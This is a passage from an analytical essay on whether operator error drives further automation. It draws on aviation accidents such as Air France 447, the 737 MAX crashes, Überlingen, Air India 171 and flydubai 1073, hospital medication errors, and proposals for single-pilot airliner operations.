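Their last reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose a hospital's nurses find 200 mismatches a year between a cabinet's screen and the medication record, and the screen is right in 190 of them because a doctor has changed the order. A nurse who follows the screen will be right 95 percent of the time. But a reviewer who starts with a harmed patient sees one of the other ten cases, where the mismatch looks like an obvious warning. Following the screen is still a bad rule, because ten wrong drugs a year is a lot and a phone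 call to check takes little time. The reviewer needs to know about the 190 harmless cases to see that the problem is a rule many nurses might follow, not one careless person.

The crew of Air France 447 omitted the emergency manoeuvre after an airspeed failure. Crews in earlier airspeed failures had also omitted it and survived, but the omission looks much worse in the crew that crashed. Woods and colleagues describe the link between process and outcome as loose, and discuss standards for judging how people worked instead of how events turned out.

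Hindsight can be as unfair to designers and managers as it is to operators. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some people blame him, but then "enlightened" people blame the organization. The managers and designers protest that they could not have known the consequences and had deadlines and budgets to meet, and the enlightened people have no good answer. An investigator who moves the blame from a nurse to a software designer still has to ask what the designer could reasonably have foreseen.

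The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Asiana 214 partly fits this description. The NTSB named the crew's actions as the probable cause and listed Boeing's inadequate documentation only as a contributing factor. But the crew could see their airspeed and could have added power at any time, so they had more control than the term suggests.

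### The missing count of rescues

Even a perfect count of operators' errors would leave out the problems that operators prevent. Investigators open a file when something goes wrong, but when a nurse questions an odd dose and the pharmacy corrects it, there may be no trace of it except a phone call.

Suppose that crews on 100,000 flights meet 1,000 technical or weather problems, resolving 990 of them while the other 10 become incidents. The crews also cause 30 incidents by their own mistakes on flights where nothing else was wrong. Human error then accounts for 30 of the 40 incidents, or 75 percent, so automation seems able to prevent many incidents. But a machine that replaced the crews would also have to handle the 1,000 problems. If it resolved 90 percent of them, there would be 100 incidents instead of 40, none caused by pilot error.

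More generally, let E be the number of incidents that operators cause and D the number of problems they face. They resolve a share r of those problems. A machine would resolve a share q and would cause M new incidents of its own. Replacing the operators reduces the number of incidents only if

D(r − q) + M < E.

In the example, even a machine that never caused an incident would have to resolve more than 96 percent of the problems to be an improvement. A designer cannot tell from the 75 percent figure whether a real machine would meet this condition, because the figure leaves out the problems that operators resolve.

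This does not show that operators are worth keeping. If the crews resolved only 60 percent of the problems, a machine that resolved the same share and caused no incidents would be safer. Most automation added in response to operator error also leaves the operator in place. A new device then improves safety if it prevents more incidents than it adds. It can add incidents through its own faults, or because operators fail to resolve problems they would have resolved before, having become complacent, followed wrong advice or lost practice.

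### Safety rules, money and liability

Organizations may favour technology even if they don't blame the operator. Safety engineers commonly rank removing the hazard as the best remedy, followed by engineered barriers, with procedures and training lower down. Their reasoning is that a barrier works the same way whoever is on duty, whereas training depends on people remembering it. An investigator who follows such a ranking may recommend a device after an error without thinking the operator was careless.

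Staff are also expensive. If a ward gives 300 doses a day and a second nurse spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take ten hours of nursing time every day. Software has its own costs, but they don't grow in the same way with every dose. Airlines face a similar choice. Aviation analyst Saj Ahmad told Khaleej Times (*Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion*, 2026) that putting extra pilots on every flight would be a major burden because pilots are highly paid and hard to recruit.

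Companies may also automate to save money, which complicates the argument that errors drive automation. Airliners once carried a flight engineer who managed the electrical, hydraulic and other systems. By the 1970s, automation could do much of this work, and the engineers lost their jobs. An airline might want such a change for the savings even if flight engineers never made a mistake. When a company adopts a device after an accident, it may be responding to the accident, or it may be using the accident to justify something it already wanted to do.

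Liability can protect existing technology. Woods and colleagues point out that organizations have invested heavily in systems they cannot easily change, and that the causes a researcher identifies can be used in legal disputes over who pays for the damage. A finding of operator error leaves those systems as they are. However, liability can also discourage new automation, because a manufacturer that automates a pilot's decision may be held liable for the outcome.

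### The action hierarchy in hospitals

Hospitals have a formal ranking of remedies called the action hierarchy. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it for reviews of incidents, and the National Patient Safety Foundation included a version in its 2015 guidance on root cause analysis, a structured review of how an incident happened. It sorts remedies by how well they are likely to work without relying on people's memory and attention. These are some examples from each level:

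| Strength | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Change the building; make the wrong action physically impossible; simplify the process; standardize equipment |
| Intermediate | Modify software; add staff or reduce workload; reduce distractions; use checklists; train with simulations and regular refreshers |
| Weaker | Add double checks or warnings; write a new policy; hold ordinary training sessions |

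The hierarchy puts software changes in the same group as extra staff, and several of its strongest remedies need no computer, so it does not simply rank automation above people. For example, if a hospital stops keeping a dangerous concentrate on its wards, staff can't pick it up there by mistake. A pop-up alert is a software change but works as a warning, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about how strong it is.

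In the phenytoin case, telling pharmacy staff to read drug names carefully would be a weak remedy. Requiring them to type at least four letters would be stronger, because "dila" and "dilt" bring up different drugs. This changes the software but automates no further decisions, so it hardly counts as extending automation. Having the software compare each drug with the patient's diagnosis and block the order if they do not match would be a larger step.

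The ranking also leaves out side effects. A strong remedy reliably prevents the original error but can still create a different one. Blocking orders that do not match a diagnosis would stop a diltiazem order for a patient with seizures, but it might also delay urgent treatment for a patient whose diagnosis nobody has entered yet. A review team that chooses the strongest available action still has to estimate what else that action will change.

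### The case for automating after an error

More automation is often a sensible response to operator error. A person who accidentally selects the wrong line on a list already intends to select the right one, so telling them to be careful helps little. In Skitka's study, for example, students who were told that they must check the automated aid did not clearly make fewer errors.

Machines are also better than people at some tasks. Software can compare every prescription with a list of allergies without getting tired or being called away. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, correct warnings prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions, and a reminder or short course is unlikely to prevent as many. The students in Skitka's study scored higher overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

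A hospital that refused to automate because automation can cause errors would accept many errors it could prevent. The stronger criticism of responding to errors with more automation is that organizations may adopt a device without estimating the new harm it could cause. This criticism is about how organizations make decisions, so it applies equally to a new policy or an extra checklist, which can also take attention from other work.

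### Do people forgive machines less?

People who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to turn to a human alternative, even if the algorithm performs better. Psychologists call this tendency "algorithm aversion." A hospital whose doctors react this way might abandon useful decision support after one bad recommendation. Re-automation would meet little resistance if people instead blamed operators and trusted machines.

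The clearest way to test for a double standard is to give people the same account of a mistake and vary only whether a person or a machine made it. Even then, the result may depend on whether researchers ask who is to blame for the mistake or what people would rely on in future. Someone might assign most of the blame for a crash to the pilot and still refuse to board an aircraft without one. A decision to automate depends on what people are willing to rely on.

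Experiments on operators give mixed results. A single failure strongly affected Manzey and colleagues' participants, which is consistent with aversion, but a failure did not deter Riley's students from using automation. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed it too readily, so people can evidently depend on a machine they have a low opinion of.

These participants were operators who had to get through a task, whereas the managers who decide whether to buy more automation see summaries and budgets and have time to think. An experiment on whether operator error leads to more automation should therefore test managers. Researchers could describe identical incidents to them, attribute each to either the operator or the existing software, and ask them to divide a fixed budget among staff, training and technology.

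### What investigators recommend

The recommendations after the accidents and errors described so far were mixed and did not simply favor automation. After Air France 447, the BEA wanted regulators to review the logic behind the stall warning and the flight director, and to require practice in stall recovery. The NTSB's requests after Asiana 214 were also mixed, and ISMP Canada's recommendations after the phenytoin error included changes to procedures.

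All of these organizations asked for changes to training or procedures, and the two accident investigators also asked for changes to equipment. However, a warning that works properly at low speed is closer to the better feedback Sarter wants than to automation that does more of the flying. Counting every technical recommendation as "more automation" would hide this difference.

Some airline instructors were asking for less reliance on automation long before either crash. Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, told pilots in a 1997 talk played on 99% Invisible that they had become too dependent on the magenta guidance lines on their screens. He did not blame them, saying "we created you like this". He advised them to practise flying with the autopilot and autothrottles off when conditions were suitable. The FAA's later alert and advice on manual flying took the same approach.

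The action hierarchy used in hospitals is evidence that review teams do not call for automation after every error. It is meant to steer them away from retraining and new policies, which are inexpensive and easy to recommend. It would hardly be necessary if they already chose automation every time.

A few well-known cases cannot show what organizations usually do. A proper test would classify every recommendation in all the incident reviews from a defined group of hospitals or airlines over several years, and compare incidents that reviewers blamed on operators with those they blamed on equipment. If belief in human error leads organizations to add automation, requests for new automation should be more common after the incidents blamed on operators.

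Even that count could mislead, because a memo to staff and a new hospital-wide computer system would each count as one recommendation. A hospital might issue 20 reminders for every system it buys, and the system might still change nurses' work far more. Researchers would have to track which recommendations the organization carried out, what they cost and whether they lasted.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, a Boeing 787-8 flying as Air India flight 171 crashed 32 seconds after lifting off from Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) released a preliminary report a month later. According to Financial Express's *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026), both fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, just after take-off, which cut off fuel to the engines. The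 switches then moved back to "run", and an attempt to restart the engines began in the final seconds.

One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The preliminary report did not identify the speakers or establish why the switches had moved, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). On 18 November 2026, the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage, but the AAIB had not yet published its final report.

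The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes two main theories. One is that a pilot moved the switches, which first circulated widely in Western media. The other is a major electrical or systems failure, which has support among Indian pilots, some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers.

The case shows why hidden causes are hard to trace. The flight recorder registered a cutoff signal. Financial Express reports that the separate memory of the engine control computers could indicate where the command came from and whether the signal is consistent with a hand moving the switches. A detailed examination of the engines could show whether they were working normally when the fuel stopped. This work takes many months, but the public learned of the cockpit conversation within weeks.

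Early attention to the pilots fits the account by Woods and colleagues, but the AAIB has not endorsed that focus. On the first anniversary of the AI171 crash, the bureau said the only purpose of an investigation was to improve safety, "not to apportion blame or liability", and asked the media and the public not to speculate (Patel, 2026, *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review*).

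The legal dispute over Air India 171 has been about who should investigate and what they should disclose, not about automation. Saxena (2026) reports in *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe* that the captain's father and a safety organization asked the Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation. Without an established cause, the crash cannot count as an operator error, let alone one that led to more automation.

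The final report may change this debate. If it concludes that a pilot moved the switches by mistake, a call for software that blocks a fuel cutoff just after take-off would fit the pattern of responding to operator error with more automation. Such software would need to distinguish a mistaken cutoff from a necessary one, such as one made during an engine fire.

### Flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, flydubai flight 1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv, dropped more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. The airline said there had been an altercation on the flight deck. The Associated Press's *Inside FlyDubai's 4-hour ordeal* (2026) describes a wounded captain fighting off his copilot and credits passengers with regaining control, while the airline said off-duty flydubai crew on board secured the aircraft. The plane landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia, and the attorney general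 of the United Arab Emirates ordered an investigation.

If these accounts are correct, the cause was an attack, not an operator's mistake. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, an opinion article named after the captain, argues that this distinction matters for design. Engineers reduce errors by treating them as statistical problems, but a person who intends to crash can choose actions that defeat the safeguards.

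Some responses to operator error call for more automation. Boeing plans a system to protect its aircraft from accidental and deliberate crashes, with pilots keeping the final say, according to ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It is hard to see how such a system could stop a pilot intent on crashing unless it could identify which of the two pilots to obey.

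Mint's opinion piece *In a world of drones and self-driving cars* suggests that aviation may need more technical protection, but warns that software that can overrule a pilot could fail or be hacked. The article adds that the reinforced cockpit door, which regulators required after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, hindered the rescue because the captain had to unlock it before anyone could help him.

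Others drew the opposite lesson about automation. In *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), former Boeing instructor Mohan Ranganathan said pilots relied too much on automation and were losing their manual skills. He called for more rest for pilots and tougher penalties for those who fail drug or alcohol tests. The opinion article in The Indian Express concluded that an aircraft should either be fully autonomous or keep two people at the controls, so that each can check the other.

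A similar argument followed the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a copilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. Patrick Smith complained in Ask the Pilot's *pilotless planes* that commentators were using the disaster to talk about the shrinking role of pilots. He particularly objected to an experienced pilot's claim that airliners "fly themselves" for most of a flight, which he called misleading.

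Airlines did not adopt remote control after the attacks of 2001 or the Germanwings crash. In 2006, Boeing patented an "uninterruptible autopilot" that would lock out the pilots and give control to a qualified pilot on the ground, but nobody has put it into service. The Indian Express attributes the delay partly to regulators, who have not been willing to decide who would have the authority to use it. A ground override could stop a pilot from deliberately crashing an aircraft, but it would also let someone outside the aircraft take control from a pilot who is flying safely.

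## Cockpit systems added after accidents and the failures that followed

Boeing's "uninterruptible" autopilot never entered service, but airliners carry several other devices that regulators required after crashes. Their histories show how further automation affected the original hazard and whether it gave crews something new to depend on.

### Terrain warning

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 descending towards Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft was working normally, but its crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Specialists call this kind of accident controlled flight into terrain. The FAA soon required large airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system.

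This device relies on a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground to measure the aircraft's height above the terrain directly below. An alarm sounds if that height shrinks too quickly, or if the aircraft gets close to the ground without its wheels and flaps set for landing. The altimeter cannot detect terrain ahead, so the alarm gives little warning of a steep mountainside. At 240 knots an aircraft covers a nautical mile in 15 seconds. If the ground starts to rise only a mile before the point of impact, the alarm, the pilots' reaction and the climb have to happen within those 15 seconds.

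On 20 December 1995, the crew of American Airlines flight 965 accepted a more direct night approach to Cali, Colombia, which left them little time to prepare. One of the pilots wanted to steer to a beacon called Rozo and typed its chart identifier, R, into the flight management computer. The computer listed a different beacon first, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the pilot selected it. The Boeing 757 turned towards Bogotá, more than 100 miles away, and kept descending. It hit a mountain after the crew turned back.

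The ground-proximity alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots added full power and pulled up, but did not retract the speed brakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

Colombian investigators blamed the crew for continuing the approach when they no longer knew where they were. They also noted that the computer and the printed charts named beacons differently. The beacon mix-up resembles the confusion of phenytoin with diltiazem in the Canadian pharmacy. Automated navigation had helped create the danger, and the alarm added after earlier crashes sounded too late to prevent this one.

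Engineers were already developing a warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and projects the flight path forward. It typically gives a caution about a minute before a projected impact and a command to pull up about 30 seconds before. In 2000 the FAA adopted a rule requiring it on airliners.

Crews now depend on the terrain warning system having a correct map and an accurate position, and they have to believe its warnings. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. The system had warned of terrain, but the captain switched it off, apparently because he suspected a fault in the map. Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, can also make the position wrong. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) uses spoofing as an example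 of a fault that is especially hard for pilots to detect, because nothing alerts them to it.

If the system fails to warn of terrain, the crew is in roughly the same position as crews in 1974, before these systems were required, unless they have become less careful because they expect a warning. A false warning usually leads only to an unnecessary climb, but pilots who get false warnings repeatedly learn to ignore real ones. Large airliners now seldom fly into terrain while under the crew's control. Map-based warnings are probably a large part of the reason, but navigation also improved over the same years.

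### Collision avoidance

On 31 August 1986, a light aircraft strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, California, and collided with an Aeroméxico airliner, killing 82 people in the air and on the ground. Neither crew seems to have seen the other aircraft in time, and the controller had not noticed the light aircraft. The US Congress responded in 1987 by requiring collision-avoidance systems on airliners.

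The collision avoidance system exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon the aircraft will meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At high altitude, the system issues a command about 35 seconds before they would meet, when they are still almost 9 nautical miles apart. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

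When collision-avoidance systems command one crew to climb and another to descend, each crew's safety depends on the other's response. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided when one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's command to climb. The other crew was also descending, as its system had commanded. About 100 people were hurt in the last-second manoeuvres.

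Conflicting instructions from a controller and a collision-avoidance system led to a fatal collision near Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations while technicians serviced some of his equipment, noticed late that a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb, and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

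The Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction over a correct machine command, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. German investigators cited the crew's descent and the controller's late reaction as immediate causes. They also found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew's choice is hard to treat as simple disobedience.

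The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If neither aircraft had carried the device, the Boeing would presumably have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. Either the controller's instruction or the device's commands could have kept the aircraft apart, but having both created a hazard.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow the system's command even if a controller contradicts it. Engineers also made the software better at reversing a command when both aircraft move the same way. Airbus then introduced an option that lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre, first on the A380 in 2009. This removes the delay while a pilot reacts and the risk that the pilot will steer the wrong way. Rutten and colleagues warn that an unexpected automatic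 manoeuvre could surprise a pilot and interrupt another task.

None of these changes helps if the other aircraft's transponder is off. In September 2006, the pilots of a business jet over Brazil had apparently switched off its transponder by accident, so neither crew received a warning before the jet struck a Gol airliner. All 154 people on the airliner died.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

According to van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes was meant to compensate for the new model's stability deficiencies near a stall. Hollnagel and Dekker say it was meant to smooth out differences from earlier 737s for certification. Boeing wanted pilots of the older models to be able to fly the MAX with little new training. The software was not a response to an operator's error, so the proposed cycle does not explain why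 Boeing added it, although the software relied heavily on the operator to catch its failures.

The software, known as MCAS, operated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then adjusted the aircraft's tail to push the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this while those conditions lasted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

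On 29 October 2018, a faulty replacement sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The software began pushing the nose down once the crew retracted the flaps after take-off. The captain countered it more than 20 times before giving control to the copilot, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

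Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to recognize such a failure as runaway trim, an uncommanded movement of the tail surface, and follow an existing checklist. But van Paassen and colleagues point out that the faulty sensor also caused numerous alarms and instrument errors, so the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when the software acted. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not included these alarms when it tested unwanted activation of the software in a simulator.

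In 2020 a US House of Representatives committee reported that Boeing's safety analysis had also assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds, although one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than 10. The software would have completed less than half of one nose-down movement in 4 seconds and all of it in 10.

Van Paassen and colleagues imagine someone with knowledge of how aircraft fly monitoring the software's inputs. This person would have concluded that the sensor was broken, because it indicated a high angle of attack from the start of each flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. The pilots could not easily make this comparison because their instruments did not show the angle of attack.

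Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to return to service in November 2020 with new software and simulator training. The redesigned software acts only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once in each episode of high angle of attack.

Comparing the two sensors makes a misfire much less likely if they fail independently. Suppose each gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that uses only one sensor can misfire at that rate. If it instead compares both and switches itself off when they disagree, it can misfire only when both fail in a similar way on the same flight, which happens on at most one flight in 10 billion. It will be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000, but that is a much milder failure. The benefit is smaller if one cause can affect both sensors, as ice probably did with the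 speed probes on Air France 447.

An earlier accident had shown that a bad sensor could make a 737's automation act wrongly. In 2009, a faulty radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight approaching Amsterdam switched the autothrottle to the mode used just before touchdown. The autothrottle reduced power while the aircraft was still in the air, and nine people died in the crash.

People disagree about how much the MAX pilots' skill mattered. William Langewiesche, who had criticized the Air France 447 crew, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2019 that poor airmanship was central to the MAX crashes. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same failure in the same aircraft, turned off the electric trim and landed safely. But a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them find the solution.

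Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance" against software that nobody had told them about. This is accurate for Lion Air, but Boeing and the FAA had issued warnings about the failure before the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian crew turned off the electric trim but could not then move the tail surface by hand at their high speed. After they restored electric power, the software pushed the nose down again. The NTSB accepted the software's role but complained that Ethiopia's final report had not adequately examined the crew's performance, including how they managed their speed.

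*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, an older analysis, treats problems with cockpit automation as breakdowns in coordination between operators and machines, rather than as over-automation or human error. It describes similar patterns among physicians using computers in critical care. This diagnosis fits the MAX well, because the software and the pilots acted on different information. Although better flying might have saved either aircraft, the focus on coordination should not obscure the fact that Boeing could have removed the hazard from every MAX by comparing two sensors and limiting the software's power.

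### Systems that act without waiting

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns or become disoriented and dive into the ground. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance in 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

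Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would be tempted to switch off a collision-avoidance system that kept interrupting them. Its developers therefore ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. The system waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, which reduces unwanted activations but leaves little margin if the map or the predicted path is wrong.

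A widely published cockpit video from 2016 shows a trainee in Arizona losing consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 diving until the system pulls it up. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is fairly safe to assume when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

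Automatic protection can also act when there is no danger. In 2008, some angle-of-attack data on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, carried the wrong label. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that the resulting spikes were so brief that they got past the computers' checks. The flight-control system responded by pitching the nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The crew landed safely.

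Even a simple automatic device can operate in a situation its designers did not foresee. When a door plug came off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the loss of pressure activated a device that opened the cockpit door, which slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

Emergency autoland brings the same idea to light aircraft, which often have only one pilot. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself if the pilot seems unable to respond. The system then chooses an airport, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. Garmin introduced its Autoland system in 2019. More than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

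Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air with only two pilots aboard at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* quotes the operator's account that the aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the crew chose to leave the system engaged as a "conservative judgment", even though it was sending automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated.

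Autoland landed the aircraft safely, but the pilots had not collapsed and might well have landed safely themselves. They still had good reason to let the system continue, because low cabin pressure can impair judgement without a person noticing. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes Garmin confirming that all earlier uses had been tests or demonstrations. The incorrect message did no reported harm, but on a busier day it could lead controllers to divert other traffic or make wrong assumptions about what the crew could do.

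### Flying with fewer pilots

Autoland gives a lone pilot in a light aircraft a backup that was not available before. Proposals to reduce airliner crews would instead use automation to compensate for having one fewer pilot in the cockpit. Under extended minimum-crew operations, the more modest proposal, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

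Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have advocated having only one pilot in the cockpit during cruise. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* summarizes their case. Lone pilots would have to meet higher standards of health and experience, and their colleagues could sleep in a proper rest area instead of napping in the cockpit. Some long flights could operate with two pilots instead of three or four, which would ease the pilot shortage.

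The largest pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, objects that this would remove an essential layer of safety. A union lawyer quoted in its magazine responds to Airbus's argument about fatigue by saying that countries with tired pilots need better rest rules, "not fewer pilots" (Francis, 2025, *RCO Update*). Germany's pilots' union also opposes moving the second pilot to a control station on the ground. It argues that data links are not yet secure or fast enough and that the distance would make it harder for the pilots to work together (Fliegerweb, *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*).

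Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping these jobs, but their safety argument does not depend on their motives. Still, the value of a second pilot is less certain than the unions suggest. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors with an automated aid as individuals did, and three people in the Asiana 214 cockpit missed the autothrottle's mode. The proposed technology should be judged on whether it would do at least as well as an imperfect second pilot.

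The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Rutten and colleagues to study a proposal to leave one pilot at the controls while the other rests. They ran simulator experiments in an A320 and an A350, surveyed pilots, conducted interviews and drew on earlier research. In the simulations, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. European practice already allows one pilot to rest in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, so the proposal would extend a risk that airlines already accept.

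A sleeping pilot cannot take over at once. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, although Rutten and colleagues' experiment did not find an effect on performance. Air France 447 crashed less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected, so requiring a 35-minute wait after waking would be useless in a similar emergency. Participants also found a fixed waiting period unrealistic, especially if the resting pilot was the captain.

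The lone pilot may also struggle to stay awake. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A proposal meant to reduce fatigue might therefore let one pilot sleep better while making the other more tired.

Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted single-pilot period. This result is weaker than it sounds because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. In another experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose to divert to the wrong airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. One case can't establish an error rate, but a second pilot is there to catch this kind of mistake. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking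 in every task.

It is also hard to replace a colleague who would notice a pilot collapsing or becoming confused. In an earlier simulation, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. If a cabin attendant checked every 15 minutes, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for 7.5 minutes on average, five times as long. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Sensors can track a pilot's eyelids, but no single instrument detects every form of incapacitation.

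Seven minutes may do no harm if the autopilot is working and the sky is clear. It would matter in a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, where people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues assume that suitable aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically, but the sleeping pilot would still have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

A lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in and could not use the toilet. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits, which is less than the 150-minute period in the study. A threat on board could also keep the resting pilot out of the cockpit. After the Germanwings crash and the reported attack on flydubai 1073, leaving one person alone behind a locked door for longer looks hard to justify.

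Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that the proposal would cause more accidents. They could not judge how well some of the planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. They also did not expect economic benefits unless regulators relaxed the limits on flying hours.

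AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that the agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA has turned its attention to "smart cockpits", and its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* includes new work on alerting systems for large aeroplanes, which could help crews of any size.

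Supporters of reduced crews did not submit a working paper to the ICAO Assembly in 2025. The president of the US union credits the pilots' campaign for this, but EASA's results had also weakened the supporters' case. In the United States, 190 members of the House and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard.

As of late 2026, European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights in all jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. US airlines must also have at least two pilots on each flight.

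The FAA has also tightened its rules for some private jets. For over 40 years, it let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone, although it had certified those models for two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended these exemptions in late September. The agency had found falsified records and other violations among the training providers. It also calculated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one.

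That comparison is evidence that flying a two-pilot design alone is riskier than flying an aircraft certified for one pilot. It does not measure the benefit of a second pilot, because both groups flew with only one pilot. The evidence is also uncertain, because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft, not per flight hour. If the older jets flew twice as many hours as the other group, the two hourly accident rates would be the same. If they flew half as many, their rate would be four times as high. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that an owners' group has requested the data. The FAA's administrator has since said he is open to alternatives involving extra training and aircraft modifications, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, but the agency has not changed its policy.

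### Smaller hazards and new ones

Terrain warning replaced a large hazard with a smaller one. Collision avoidance probably did too, although it created the conflict between commands that contributed to the deaths at Überlingen. The evidence in its favour is that equipped airliners have rarely collided since, but this is also partly due to better air traffic control. The fighter system has a good record against a narrow and well-understood danger. Emergency autoland has not been in use long enough to judge.

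The original 737 MAX software clearly created a new hazard. It was not a response to any earlier pattern of crashes, and it contributed to 346 deaths in less than five months. A single false reading could make it keep pushing the nose down. The fighter system also moves the controls without the pilot, but it makes one brief recovery and gives control back, so the ability to act without the pilot does not by itself explain the hazard. For reduced crews, the hazard would come from removing a person before anyone has shown that a machine can do that person's checking.

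## Medication systems added after errors and the failures that followed

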